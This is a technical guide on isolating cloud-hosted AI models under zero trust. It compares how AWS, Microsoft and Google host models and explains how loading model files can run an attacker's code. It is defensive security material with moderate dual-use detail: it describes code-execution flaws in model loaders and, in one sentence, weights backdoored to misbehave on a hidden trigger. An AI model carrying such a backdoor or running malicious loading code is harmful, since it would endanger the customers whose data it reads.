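# Zero trust for cloud-hosted AI models: isolating the model from the provider's infrastructure

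## How a hosted model runs, and what zero trust asks of its host

Zero trust is an approach to computer security in which no user, machine or program is trusted because of its location. A system built this way checks every access request, including those from inside its own network.

The approach matters for hosted AI because most organisations that use a large model do not run it themselves. One company (the model maker) trains the model, another (the cloud provider) runs it in its data centres, and customers send it questions over the network. Each customer is a tenant of the cloud service, with its own accounts, data and permissions, and the controls that separate tenants' data and workloads form the tenant boundary. The provider therefore hosts another company's files and code next to its own systems and near the data of all its tenants. Isolating the model means setting up the machines,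 credentials and networks so that a problem inside the model's machine does not spread beyond it.

Hosting a model carries two risks that need different remedies. Hostile code may run on the model's machine and try to reach other systems, which isolation can contain. The model's answers can also do harm, and they cross the isolation boundary by design because the customer pays to receive them. Telling these risks apart requires some knowledge of how a hosted model answers a question.

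### The path of a request

A model maker delivers a set of files called the model artifact. Weights, the numbers that training produced, make up nearly all of its size. Configuration files describe how to use the weights, and some artifacts also contain code that runs on loading. vLLM's *Architecture Overview* gives the example of a large model whose 405 billion weights take up roughly 810 gigabytes. A common type of GPU, the chip that does the arithmetic, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the example splits the model across sixteen GPUs, with about 50 gigabytes on each.

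A model's weights need an inference engine, such as the widely used vLLM, to load them, compute answers and turn those answers into responses.

A customer's question reaches the engine as an ordinary web request to an endpoint, the network address where the hosted model accepts requests. The request must include proof of who sent it. *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, Anthropic's guide to using its Claude models through Microsoft's AI platform, lists two kinds of proof. One is an API key, a secret string that the customer copies from the platform's web portal, and the other is a token from Microsoft's identity service, Entra ID, which typically expires after an hour. A request with a wrong key or an expired token fails authentication, the check on who is asking, and gets a 401 error. A request from a genuine account that lacks the right role passes authentication but fails authorisation, the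 check on what the account may do, and gets a 403 error.

Permission to query a model is also separate from permission to create or reconfigure the service. The systems that create, configure and authorise workloads form the control plane. In Microsoft Foundry, control-plane actions such as creating a deployment require different permissions from everyday work such as uploading files.

A busy model runs as many identical copies, so the service has to choose one for each request. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, has an extension for this, described in its *Introducing Gateway API Inference Extension* (2025). A gateway matches the request to a pool of servers, and a selection component then chooses one by comparing their queue lengths, memory use and loaded adapters (small add-ons that customise a model). *Simple is Better* (2026), a paper on request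 scheduling, describes a similar arrangement in providers' clusters, where a global scheduler chooses a destination for each request.

Inside the chosen copy, several processes handle each request. In vLLM, an API server process receives the request and splits the text into tokens, the word fragments the model computes on. An engine core process decides which requests to run next and manages the memory they need. One worker process per GPU holds the weights and does the computing. A server with four GPUs usually runs six processes: one API server, one engine core and four workers.

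The model answers a prompt in two phases. In the first, *prefill*, it processes the whole prompt and produces the first token of the answer. In the second, *decode*, it produces the remaining tokens one after another. To avoid repeating work, the engine stores its intermediate results for the prompt and the answer so far in a part of GPU memory called the key-value cache. To keep an expensive chip busy, engines process many requests together in a batch. *LLM-Emu* (2026), a paper about emulating such engines, notes that the mix of requests in a batch and the memory they occupy change at every iteration. vLLM divides the cache into fixed-size blocks and keeps a table of where each request's data lies. If several customers use the same copy of a model, software bookkeeping of this kind keeps their prompts apart on the chip.

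Microsoft describes the models it hosts as stateless, meaning that the model stores no prompts or answers. This is accurate about the weights, which don't change when people use the model. But the system that serves the model matters more when assessing isolation, and *Simple is Better* points out that serving is *stateful*: a request's cached data can remain in GPU or CPU memory after the answer is complete.

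The engine turns the model's output tokens back into text. The provider may filter the text at this stage, as Microsoft does for harmful content in both prompts and answers. If the customer has offered the model tools, which are functions it can request, a response parser also looks for tool calls, outputs that a program will treat as instructions to act. vLLM's *Tool Calling* distinguishes strict modes, which force a call's arguments into the declared format, from an automatic mode, in which the model writes freely and the parser extracts what it can, so the arguments may be malformed. The strict modes constrain only the format, so a correctly formatted call could still delete the wrong file.

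NVIDIA's *Tool Call Parsing (Dynamo)*, which documents the company's serving software, describes tool calling as returning arguments for the customer's application to execute. In that arrangement, the action happens on the customer's side, not in the parser, after the response has left the model's machine.

### The layers around the engine

How far hostile code in the engine could get depends on what the engine shares with its neighbours, and that differs for each layer around the engine.

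A process is a running program with its own memory. All processes on a machine share the kernel, the core of the operating system that controls files, memory and devices. They usually share the disk and network connection too. The parts of an inference engine rely on this sharing. For example, vLLM's workers use the machine's file system and shared memory.

A container is an isolated group of processes with its own view of the files and the network. It shares a kernel with the other containers on its host, so a single kernel flaw can expose all of them.

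A virtual machine has its own kernel and looks like a complete computer to the software inside it. Virtual machines on the same host share the physical processor, memory and network card, but taking over the kernel of one does not by itself give an attacker access to the others.

A hypervisor is the software that runs virtual machines and keeps them apart. Microsoft runs all customer code on Azure, its cloud, in virtual machines above a hypervisor that sits directly on the hardware. Every virtual machine on the computer depends on that one hypervisor.

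The host is the physical machine and its system software, and the virtual machines are its guests. Azure's host operating system runs in its own privileged virtual machine, which Microsoft says has direct access to the physical devices and gives the guests virtual ones. Guests send hardware requests to the host through a shared-memory channel. This keeps them away from the real devices, but the software that handles their requests has far more power than they do. A flaw in that software could let code inside a container or virtual machine gain access to the host, which is called an escape.

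The risk on the provider's network, beyond the host, is lateral movement, the use of one system to reach others. Microsoft describes packet filters that block all traffic when a virtual machine starts and then open specific exceptions. A guest may send traffic to the public internet and to other machines in the same virtual network, but not to Azure's management systems. The controller that assigns work to each machine opens connections to the software agents there and treats even their replies as untrusted. The agents cannot open connections to the controller, so Microsoft claims that a compromised machine running customer code cannot attack it.

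### What the three parties fear from one another

These layers matter more because the data inside them has to be readable. Computing an answer requires full access to the inputs, the weights and the outputs, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by Pattern Labs, an AI security company, and Anthropic, a model maker. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist but are too slow at this scale. So at some point the customer's prompt and the model maker's weights are unencrypted in a machine's memory, and both parties have reason to ask who controls that machine.

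The model maker worries that a provider's administrator, or an intruder with an administrator's powers, could copy its weights. When a model runs on a customer's own premises, the customer could copy them too.

The customer worries about its prompts and the model's answers. Cohere's *Security Model*, from another model maker, states that a conventional infrastructure provider can read anything in the host's memory. The exception is confidential computing, which uses hardware to keep a workload's memory unreadable to the host and its operators. The customer may also suspect the model maker of keeping or misusing what people type.

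Conversely, NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* notes that the cloud provider cannot assume a workload from a model maker or a tenant is benign, because it may contain malicious code, try to raise its own privileges or attack the host.

Addressing one of these fears can make another worse. Inspecting a workload closely helps the provider catch hostile code, but it also makes it easier for the provider to read the customer's data. Hardware that hides a workload's memory from the provider protects the customer and the model maker, but the provider then cannot inspect what it is running.

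### Zero trust in the NIST standard

*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued as Special Publication 800-207, is the standard account of zero trust. Zero trust addresses a weakness in older networks, which put a strong barrier at the edge but gave broad access to anyone who passed it, so an intruder who got through could move about freely. The Jericho Forum publicised the case against relying on network location in 2004, and John Kindervag, at the research firm Forrester, later coined the term "zero trust".

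NIST's definition begins from "a network viewed as compromised". On such a network the aim is to make an accurate decision about each request and to grant the least privilege that will do. Seven tenets follow, which in condensed form are:

1. Treat every data source and computing service as a resource.
2. Secure all communication, wherever on the network it takes place.
3. Grant access to individual resources, session by session, with the fewest privileges that the task needs.
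4. Base each decision on a dynamic policy that considers the requester's identity, the state of its software and device, and the circumstances.
5. Monitor the integrity and security of every asset, and trust none inherently.
6. Authenticate and authorise before allowing access, and keep re-evaluating afterwards.
7. Collect information about assets, traffic and requests, and use it to improve security.

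Rose and colleagues present the tenets as an ideal that an organisation may not fully reach. The tenets do not cover use by anonymous members of the public, since an organisation cannot impose its internal policies on them.

Two roles put the tenets into practice. A *policy decision point* decides whether a request may proceed. It consists of a policy engine, which grants, denies or revokes access, and a policy administrator, which carries out the decision by opening or closing the connection and issuing any credential for the session. A *policy enforcement point* sits in the traffic path and permits, monitors and ends connections according to those decisions. In the request path above, the gateway that rejects an expired token is an enforcement point, and the identity service and role assignments behind it supply the decision.

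The implicit trust zone is the area past the enforcement point. Rose and colleagues compare it to an airport boarding area, where passengers mingle after one security check and are all trusted to the same degree. The checkpoint can't apply further policy to people who have passed it, so the zone should be as small as possible and the check as close as possible to whatever needs protecting. A shared inference engine is an implicit trust zone because requests from different customers pass the gateway one at a time and then share a batch and a GPU's memory, with no identity check between them.

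The standard applies to programs as well as people, since its "subjects" include applications and other non-human entities. This matters for a hosted model because the model's machine makes requests of its own, for example to fetch files from storage. If an attacker takes over the engine and uses it to request another tenant's files, a zero-trust service checks whether that workload is allowed to read them, even if the request comes from inside the data centre.

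### Microsoft's use of the term, and "just software"

In March 2025 Microsoft published *Securing generative AI models on Azure AI Foundry* (the platform is now Microsoft Foundry), a statement on how it protects itself and its customers from a bad model. Microsoft argues that models are "just software" that runs in Azure virtual machines, is reached through an API, and has no special ability to break out. It says Azure already defends against the hostile non-AI software that attackers run there every day, and Foundry inherits those defences. Microsoft calls this a "zero-trust" architecture because "Azure services do not assume that things running on Azure are safe!"

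Microsoft's idea is narrower than NIST's. The NIST standard concerns who may have access to what, and requires a decision about each request. In Microsoft's statement, the provider assumes the worst about a workload and contains it. A provider could contain models well and still grant access carelessly, or the reverse. NVIDIA uses the phrase differently, for designs in which the workload does not trust the host. When a provider advertises zero trust for its AI models, a buyer therefore has to find out which party distrusts which.

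Microsoft's reasoning about escapes is sound. A file of weights has no more power over a hypervisor than any other file, and the code that loads it runs with the guest's privileges. But hostile code may not need to escape. The default rules described above let an Azure guest send traffic to the public internet, so code inside the guest could send out any data it can read. Preventing that requires limits on the guest's credentials and on its egress, the traffic that leaves it. Microsoft's reasoning also doesn't cover the model's answers, which leave through the API as intended.

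In addition to containing models, Microsoft scans its most prominent ones for malware, known and unknown vulnerabilities, backdoors and signs of tampering. For DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that was drawing intense attention at the time, it also had experts examine the source code and attack the system. Yet Microsoft concedes in the same statement that "no scans can detect all malicious action", so the isolation has to be good enough to contain a malicious model that passed every scan. Microsoft also advises customers to rely on their trust in intermediaries such as itself and, above all, in the model's provider. That advice is sensible for third-party software but odd in an account of zero trust.

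In the statement, Microsoft promised that no model hosted on Azure allowed access to or from the company that made it. That promise no longer holds for every model. Microsoft still makes it for Azure Direct Models, including OpenAI's, which Microsoft hosts itself and which have no contact with services their makers run. But for Claude in Foundry, Microsoft now states that "Anthropic operates the inference" and processes the data, even when the hardware is Azure's, so customers have to check the arrangement for each model.

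### Four routes to harm

Security controls fail when people use them against the wrong danger. NCC Group, a security consultancy, tests its clients' AI applications by attacking them. Its paper *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles* reports that many organisations confuse filtering a model's content with designing a secure system, which leads to serious vulnerabilities. The opposite mistake is to expect a virtual machine, which isolates the model, to stop it from giving a bad answer. The table groups the dangers by where the harm begins.

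| Route to harm | How it happens | Kind of control that meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Code in the artifact | Malicious code runs when the engine loads the model's files | Checks on the files before loading; isolation of the machine, with few credentials and little egress, for whatever the checks miss |
| A flaw in the inference engine | A hostile request takes over the engine or exposes other customers' data | Prompt patching; the same isolation; separate engines for tenants that must not share memory |
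| An output that a person or program relies on | A false, biased or insecure answer leaves through the endpoint like any other | Testing the model for its intended use, filtering, and review of answers before anyone acts on them; isolation does not help |
| An output that is executed | An application carries out a tool call or runs code that the model wrote | Authorisation of each action, minimal permissions for the tools, and a sandbox or human approval where the action takes place |

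## Choosing where the model runs and who owns the machine

A customer's choice of hosting product determines much of a model's isolation, before anyone configures firewalls or permissions. The customer can call a model that the cloud provider runs for all its customers, reserve a managed endpoint, run an inference engine on rented virtual machines, or use a smaller company that specialises in GPUs or model hosting. To compare these options, the customer needs to know whose account holds the machine, who can log in to it, which customers share an engine process and who patches the software.

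### The four arrangements

With a shared pay-per-token API, the machine runs in the provider's account. The customer can send requests but cannot log in to the machine, and the provider normally patches everything from the host to the inference engine. Providers rarely state which customers share a process, but the pricing suggests that many do. Customers pay only for tokens, so the provider earns nothing from an idle GPU and has a strong reason to fill each batch with several customers' requests.

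A managed endpoint on reserved compute usually gives the customer its own engine, while the provider keeps the machine in its account and handles patching. Customers should check what "reserved" means, though. Microsoft also sells *provisioned throughput* on Foundry, which Microsoft's *Announcing Foundry Managed Compute* (2026) describes as reserved throughput units for steady load with consistent latency. Customers shouldn't take this promise about speed to mean they get separate hardware.

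When a customer runs the model on its own virtual machines, its own administrators log in to them, and no other customer's requests enter the engine. The provider still controls the underlying host and hypervisor, which may also run other customers' virtual machines. The customer must maintain everything inside the guest. Microsoft, arguing for its managed alternative, lists the work: obtaining GPU machines, operating Kubernetes, setting up networking and authentication, running the engine, hardening containers, and patching the flaws that continually appear in the engine, the base image and the GPU software. If the customer neglects this work, an engine on a private machine can easily be riskier than a well-patched shared one.

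Private machines can also waste money on unused GPUs. Each virtual machine in Azure's ND family has eight GPUs. Foundry's launch price for an H100, a widely used NVIDIA GPU, was $7.91 an hour, which Microsoft says matches the equivalent virtual machine. At that rate, eight cost about $63 an hour, even if the model needs only one. Azure has smaller GPU machines in other families, so this is more a reason to choose the machine carefully than to avoid private machines.

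A smaller GPU cloud or model-hosting platform may offer any of these arrangements, so a buyer can infer little about isolation from the type of provider. Crusoe (2026), a GPU cloud company, runs open-weight models (models with published weights) as a managed service and now also accepts models that customers trained themselves. Fireworks AI, a model-hosting platform, offers per-token, reserved and custom-model modes through Microsoft Foundry after a single opt-in for each Azure subscription. Before anyone opts in, a security team should establish whether Microsoft or Fireworks runs the machines. A managed service looks the same from outside whether its engine has its own virtual machine or runs in a container beside another customer's, so the buyer has to ask the provider which it uses and then test the answer.

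### Amazon Bedrock: one account per model maker

Amazon Bedrock is the model-hosting service of Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS's *Data protection* describes a design in which each AWS region has one "Model Deployment Account" per model maker, owned and operated by the Bedrock team. When a maker delivers a model, Bedrock makes a deep copy of the maker's inference and training software and places it in the account for that maker. The maker has no access to the account, so it cannot see Bedrock's logs or customers' prompts and answers. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* adds that calls to the model stay on the AWS network.

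This design protects customers well against the model maker. It also limits what one maker's bad software could reach, since other makers' models run in different accounts. But the accounts don't separate customers from each other. Two banks that use the same maker's model in the same region depend on the same deployment account. AWS doesn't say in its description whether their requests share a virtual machine or an engine process, or who fixes flaws in the maker's inference software. Because Bedrock runs a copy of that software, a fix the maker applies to its own servers presumably doesn't reach Bedrock until AWS deploys a new version.

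The account design also doesn't determine where prompts go after the model has answered. Two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, arrived on Bedrock in June 2026. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that customers who used them had to let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, which would keep the data for 30 days and have people review some of it. Anthropic wanted the data to catch attacks that its automatic filters missed. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, objected that Bedrock's entire value was being a neutral place between companies and model makers.

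The models were available for three days before Anthropic asked AWS to revoke access, citing a US export control directive. AWS now states that Bedrock does not support sharing content with model makers. If a model's maker requires human review, AWS keeps the content and may review it itself. A customer whose settings forbid this cannot use the model. A firm that relied on the deployment accounts alone would have missed both changes.

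AWS also sells Anthropic's models through a second product with a similar name, Claude Platform on AWS. AWS says that it operates the whole stack in Bedrock, while Anthropic operates Claude Platform on AWS. Claude Platform on AWS accepts AWS credentials, but both companies process the data, and AWS's certifications and audit reports don't cover the product. An approval worded only as "Claude through AWS" doesn't specify which company runs the machine.

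### Microsoft Foundry: standard deployments and managed compute

In Foundry, *standard deployments* serve Microsoft's selection of models and some partners' models, while *managed compute* serves most open-weight models. To use a standard deployment, the customer creates and names it in its Foundry resource, the Azure object that holds the customer's settings and permissions. Microsoft runs the model behind that name, unless the model is Claude.

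Microsoft changed what it meant by "managed compute" in mid-2026. In May, it described managed compute as placing a model's weights on "dedicated virtual machines", which counted against the customer's quota of Azure machines. Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog*, which covers the older "classic" portal, states that customers manage this infrastructure. By June, Microsoft was using the same name for a platform with "no virtual machines, clusters, or serving runtimes to own". Microsoft promises dedicated GPU capacity on the new platform, but says it runs on the same Kubernetes platform, with the same routing and multi-tenancy, as the pay-per-token service. Customers who approved managed compute in a security review that spring therefore approved a different boundary from the one new customers get.

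In the new version, the customer chooses a model, a type of GPU and a template that fixes the engine and its settings. Foundry then assigns the GPUs. Microsoft builds, scans, signs and patches the engine's container, and updates live deployments without asking the customer to redeploy. It also copies the weights once from Hugging Face, the main public repository of open-weight models, and keeps them in its own storage, so the deployment never needs to contact Hugging Face. The deployment can therefore run in a private network with no egress, which is an improvement over a machine that downloads its model from the internet.

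In this arrangement, the customer has its own GPUs but shares the path that leads to them. Microsoft hashes the beginning of each request at the edge of the platform, before the request reaches those GPUs, so that it can send similar prompts to the same copy of the model. A shared component of the platform therefore handles the prompt in readable form.

Anthropic operates Claude itself and offers two hosting options for it in Foundry. One runs on Azure's infrastructure and covers some of the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models. The other runs on Anthropic's infrastructure and covers every Claude model in Foundry, and it is the only option for the Fable and Mythos models. The customer chooses between them in a menu labelled "Model version", so it is easy to miss that the choice determines whose data centre receives the prompts. If a model supports both options, Azure is the default.

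### Google: a network inside Google's project

Google now calls its Vertex AI service the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, although many of its guides keep the old name. Its design for privately connected endpoints is more explicit about customers than Bedrock's. A *project* is Google Cloud's basic container for resources and permissions, and a *tenant project* is one that Google owns and uses to run a managed service for a customer. A private connection to a model takes these steps:

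1. The customer deploys a model to a private endpoint. Google runs the model in its own project, on a network that belongs to that project.
2. Google automatically creates a *service attachment* there, a connection point that exposes the model server to approved networks. Google's *Using TLS for Secure Online Predictions with Vertex AI* walks through this step for a model from Google's catalogue.
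3. The customer takes the attachment's identifier and creates a matching endpoint in its own network, with an internal address.
4. The customer's programs send requests to that internal address, and Google translates the address and forwards the traffic to the model.

Google Cloud's *About accessing Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform services through Private Service Connect endpoints* says the network on Google's side "is created exclusively for you and contains only your resources". Communication is one-way, from the customer's network to Google's. Only projects on an approved list may connect. Model endpoints with identical lists might share one attachment, but endpoints with different lists always get separate ones.

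Google Cloud's *Use private services access endpoints for online inference* describes an older method, peering, which directly links the customer's private network to the private network on Google's side.

Google's wording is the strongest of the three providers' on this point, but it describes a network, not a dedicated physical host or GPU. It also applies to services that customers reach through these private connections, so it isn't evidence about Google's shared pay-per-token models.

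With agents, programs in which a model takes actions through tools, traffic can also flow from the provider's network into the customer's. According to the *Vertex AI Agent Engine Networking Overview*, Google runs agents in a tenant network too, but can give them an interface into the customer's private network so that they can reach machines there. An attacker who takes over an agent could use the same interface for lateral movement.

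### What "isolated within the customer tenant boundary" means

Microsoft's 2025 statement on securing models said that all models hosted on Azure are "isolated within the customer tenant boundary". For standard deployments, the current documentation suggests that this means a shared service that checks each caller's identity and keeps each customer's data under that customer's account, rather than a sealed virtual machine for each customer.

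The clearest sign is Microsoft's instant models, a preview feature that lets a customer call a supported model by name without first creating a deployment. Without that step, it is hard to see when Microsoft could have set aside a machine for the customer.

Microsoft's use of the word "tenant" for stored data supports the same conclusion. Microsoft says that features that save message history keep it "in the customer's Azure tenant". Yet the basic setup of Foundry's agent service keeps threads, messages and files in "multitenant storage, with logical separation", meaning that software rules, not separate hardware, keep customers' data apart. If both descriptions are accurate, "tenant" describes who owns the data and who may access it, and many customers can share the same disks. The store of prompts that Microsoft keeps for abuse reviews works similarly, with each request labeled with the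 ID of the customer's resource.

Microsoft explicitly promises a stronger boundary for its hosted agents, which run customers' agent code. Each session gets its own sandbox, and Microsoft (2026) advertises "hypervisor isolation", which it says is more than process isolation. The documentation for standard model deployments includes no such promise.

All of this evidence is indirect. Microsoft promises that prompts and answers are not available to other customers, but does not say whether different customers' prompts pass through the same engine process, virtual machine or GPU. The virtual machines in the 2025 statement protect Azure from the model, but if customers share an engine inside a virtual machine, it does not protect them from one another.

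In a standard deployment, the phrase is therefore best read as access control over a shared service. In classic managed compute, it could reasonably mean a dedicated virtual machine. In the new managed compute, it means dedicated GPUs, but the boundary around the engine is unstated. The phrase no longer fits Claude, because the model maker runs the service.

Controlling access to a shared service is a reasonable design, and most cloud storage and email work this way. But it fails differently from a separate machine, because a shared engine is an implicit trust zone, and an attacker who takes it over is already past the permission checks. A customer that cannot accept this risk should ask the provider in writing whether anyone else's requests ever run in the same process, virtual machine or GPU as its own. Microsoft's and AWS's public documents do not make this clear.

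### Choosing an arrangement

| Arrangement | Who holds the machine and can log in | Who shares the engine process | Who patches the engine | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared pay-per-token API | The provider, or sometimes the model maker | Probably other customers; ask | Whoever operates the service | The catalogue has a suitable model and the data may pass through a shared service |
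| Managed endpoint on reserved compute | Usually the provider | Nobody else, if the customer reserves GPUs and not just throughput | Usually the provider | The customer wants its own engine but has no team to run one, and the provider accepts the model |
| Customer's own virtual machines | The customer, above a host that the provider controls | Nobody else | The customer | The model needs code that managed services refuse, or the customer must control the whole guest |
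| Smaller GPU cloud or hosting platform | Depends on the product | Depends on the product; ask and test | Depends on the product | Price or GPU supply matters most, and the company gives specific answers about isolation |

Suppose a firm wants an open-weight model to summarise its customers' complaint records. The model it prefers has an unusual design, and its files include Python code that the engine must run to load the weights. Engines commonly require the operator to permit this through the `trust_remote_code` setting. By enabling it, the firm would run a stranger's code on the machine that reads the complaint records.

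A pay-per-token API is an option only if a provider already offers the model. Bedrock can import custom models, but HKU SPACE's *How to configure cross-account model deployment using Amazon Bedrock Custom Model Import* says they must use a supported architecture, such as Llama or Mistral. A model that needs its own loading code probably isn't supported.

Foundry's new managed compute screens models for this kind of code. Microsoft either reworks such a model so that it no longer needs the code or excludes it from the catalogue. If the catalogue has a reworked version, the firm should consider it seriously, because Microsoft has removed the most obvious danger. But Microsoft launched the platform as a preview, without a service-level agreement, and advises against production use. Deployments were global only, which may rule them out for records that have to stay in one country. The firm can't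 upload its own copy yet, because Microsoft lists "Bring Your Own Weights" as a future feature.

Classic managed compute comes closer. It offers dedicated virtual machines and a network mode that blocks every outbound destination the customer has not approved. Microsoft tells customers who want to use Hugging Face models in that mode to add rules that let the machine reach named outside domains. Those rules are a drawback for this firm, because malicious code that runs when a model loads would have internet access from the start, though only to those domains.

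The firm should therefore use its own virtual machine, in a cloud account that holds nothing else. It should review the loading code, copy one fixed version of the code and weights into its own storage, and load the model from there on the machine, which should have no route to the internet. The firm should send the complaint records one request at a time over a private connection, so that the machine never holds a credential for the whole database. Hostile code could still read the records it processes, so blocking outbound traffic matters more here than separation from other customers.

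This choice requires someone at the firm to patch the engine whenever a serious flaw appears. If nobody can do this, the firm should replace the unusual model with one that loads without custom code, and run it on a managed service approved for production.

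## Admitting a model's files: formats, scans and provenance

The firm in the complaint-records example has to run a stranger's Python code to load the model it wants. Most models come without such code, but even a file that appears to hold only numbers can run commands when an engine opens it. A team that admits a model to its cloud account therefore has to establish that the files are safe to load, and then make sure that production loads those same files.

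### Why loading a file can run code

Python programs have long saved objects to disk with a built-in module called pickle. Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains that a pickle file holds a small program that Python runs to rebuild the object when it opens the file. This program can call functions, so an attacker who writes the file can make it run commands before the receiving software can check what kind of object it has been given. PyTorch, one of the main frameworks for building models, wraps pickle data in its own file format. Scikit-learn, a library for simpler statistical models, often uses pickle through a tool called joblib.

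PyTorch now loads files in `weights_only` mode by default, which allows tensors (the arrays of numbers that make up the weights) and a few basic types, and blocks everything else. This removes the easy attack, but the loader can have flaws of its own. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes one that let a file run commands despite the restriction, until PyTorch fixed it in version 2.6.0. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) describes another, fixed in version 2.10.0, in which a crafted file could corrupt memory and potentially run code.

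Custom loading code gives an attacker a more direct route, since the loading library runs it once the operator turns on `trust_remote_code`. Turning the setting off should prevent this, but in vLLM it hasn't always done so. OSV's *GHSA-2pc9-4j83-qjmr* (2026) describes a flaw, fixed in version 0.14.0, that made vLLM run code from a model's repository at start-up even with the setting off. According to *CVE-2026-27893* in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, versions from 0.10.1 until the fix in 0.18.0 also had the setting hard-coded to on in two model files, which overrode the operator's choice to turn it off. OSV's *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59* links this flaw to two earlier ones that vLLM had patched elsewhere in its loading process. An operator therefore shouldn't rely on the setting alone. It is safer to delete unneeded Python files from the copy that the engine sees and to block the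 engine's access to Hugging Face, from which it could fetch more.

Loading a model can run an attacker's code even if the file format avoids pickle. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues reviewed how five frameworks and five model-sharing sites handle loading, and then reverse-engineered Keras, a deep-learning framework, and Skops, a library for saving scikit-learn models (*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, 2025). Both were advertised as secure and could restore a complete model from one file. The researchers found six previously unknown vulnerabilities, three in each, all of which let an attacker run code during loading.

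Keras and Skops store a model's structure as JSON, a plain text format that cannot run by itself. The security problems arose when the loader turned names in the JSON into Python objects. A Keras file could name an ordinary Python function where the loader expected a model layer, and the loader would call it. Keras 3.9 limited imports to trusted modules, mostly its own. Digregorio and colleagues then found that a file could use Keras's own internal functions to switch off the "safe mode" meant to block such attacks. They also found that safe mode had no effect on files in an older Keras format, and that the loader didn't warn users about this. Keras 3.11.3 fixed that problem.

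Users of Skops had to approve a list of types before loading a file, but the loader did not always use the type names they had approved. Skops could also silently fall back to joblib, which uses pickle. Versions 0.12.0 and 0.13.0 fixed these flaws.

When the researchers reported the old-format problem, Google's security team replied that it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary" and that loading an untrusted model is like running untrusted code. Users seem to trust the setting more than Google does. Digregorio and colleagues surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models. Their average comfort with loading a shared Keras model rose from 4.5 to 7.8 out of 10 when the example had safe mode on, and the number worried about code execution fell from 44 to 8. The sample is small, but the change is large enough that a security team should expect colleagues to trust a setting because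 its name sounds safe.

### What safetensors removes and what it leaves

Hugging Face designed the safetensors format to store weights without executable objects. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), a file consists of a JSON header of at most 100 megabytes, which describes the tensors, and the raw numbers. It has no place for a function that Python would call. PyTorch's *Safetensors* adds that the header limit stops a malformed file from exhausting memory. Safetensors is now the default format on Hugging Face, so a team can usually refuse pickle files without giving up much choice of models.

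Safetensors became the default format after Trail of Bits, an outside auditor, reviewed it for Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that the results satisfied all three organisations. However, Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023) warned that loosely specified JSON rules could lead two programs to read the same file differently. It also found that the tool for converting PyTorch files to safetensors could run an attacker's code. A converter has to open the old file first, so anyone converting a pickle should use a disposable machine.

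The safetensors format doesn't control how other software uses the files around the weights or the text in its own header. In January 2026, Unit 42 described code-execution flaws in three research libraries: NVIDIA's NeMo, Salesforce's Uni2TS, and FlexTok, from Apple and a Swiss university. Uni2TS and FlexTok work only with safetensors files. All three libraries read settings that came with the model and passed them to Hydra, a configuration tool. The libraries used Hydra to create a few expected objects, but Hydra would call any function named in the settings. For Uni2TS, an attacker could put a hostile setting in the configuration file beside the weights. For FlexTok, the attacker could also put it in the header of the safetensors file.

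The makers of the three libraries fixed the flaws in 2025, and Unit 42 had found no attacks using them by that December. Hydra's developers wrote a list of forbidden function names, which an attacker can evade by reaching the same function under another name. NVIDIA's repair is stronger because it looks up what a name refers to and accepts only expected classes and modules. Other libraries may need similar work. Unit 42 counted more than a hundred Python libraries behind models on Hugging Face, and almost 50 of them used Hydra in some way.

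A safetensors file can also hold weights that someone has trained to misbehave on a hidden trigger. No file format can prevent that, since such weights are ordinary numbers.

### How many models bring their own code

Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, measured how common custom loading code is. They collected the file lists of every model repository on five platforms. On the three large platforms and PyTorch Hub, they counted repositories that had a "custom code" tag or contained Python files with the names that loading libraries look for. On OpenMMLab, which has its own loading library, they counted every repository.

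They put the total at about 45,000 repositories, though the platform figures add up to 46,097. Hugging Face had 36,697, or 1.74% of its 2.1 million repositories. OpenCSG had 6,165 (3.2%) and ModelScope 3,193 (4.65%). The other 42 were the entire collections of OpenMMLab and PyTorch Hub.

These repositories supply code that can run when a model loads, but they aren't necessarily hostile. File names are also an imprecise test, because a repository may contain a Python file that no engine imports. Siddiq and colleagues partly corrected for this by tracing which files loading could reach, and found 67,009 out of 128,487.

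They then ran general code-analysis tools on the reachable files, and most of the results were minor. One tool, Bandit, found weaknesses in 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, but 78% of its findings there were `assert` statements, a common and usually harmless way to check a condition. A search for malware signatures produced matches in 7% of these repositories, mostly for a 3D graphics format. Semgrep's results matter more for admission. It found issues in 4.6% of the repositories, and about two-thirds of the weaknesses it classified involved unsafe data loading, often through pickle. A reviewer who approves a model's Python code should therefore check whether that code opens further files.

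Siddiq and colleagues also tried ClamAV, a general malware scanner, and three scanners made for models: PickleScan, ModelScan and ModelAudit. None found anything in the code that could run when a model is loaded. These tools mainly inspect saved model files and not the Python code beside them, so the lack of findings doesn't show that the code is safe, and a team that runs only a model scanner has not checked the custom code.

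The platforms do little to close this gap. As of October 2025, Hugging Face was the only one of the five that documented automatic scanning of uploads, and none fully isolated custom code during loading. The researchers also read about 600 developer discussions, in which many users assumed that the trust setting only allowed a library to read metadata.

### Static scanners and runtime analysis

A static scanner reads a model file without loading it and looks for functions or structures on a list of dangerous ones. Runtime analysis loads the model on an isolated machine and records its system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. Static scanning is faster and can find a payload that would stay dormant in a test. Runtime analysis depends less on how an attacker disguised the payload, because code that steals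 a key has to open the key file however it is written.

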